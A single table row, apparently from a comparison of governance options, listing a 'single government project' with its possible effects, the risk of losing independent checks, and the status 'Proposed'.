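| Single government project | May make it permanent | Could slow it, but removes rivals | Loss of independent checks | Proposed |
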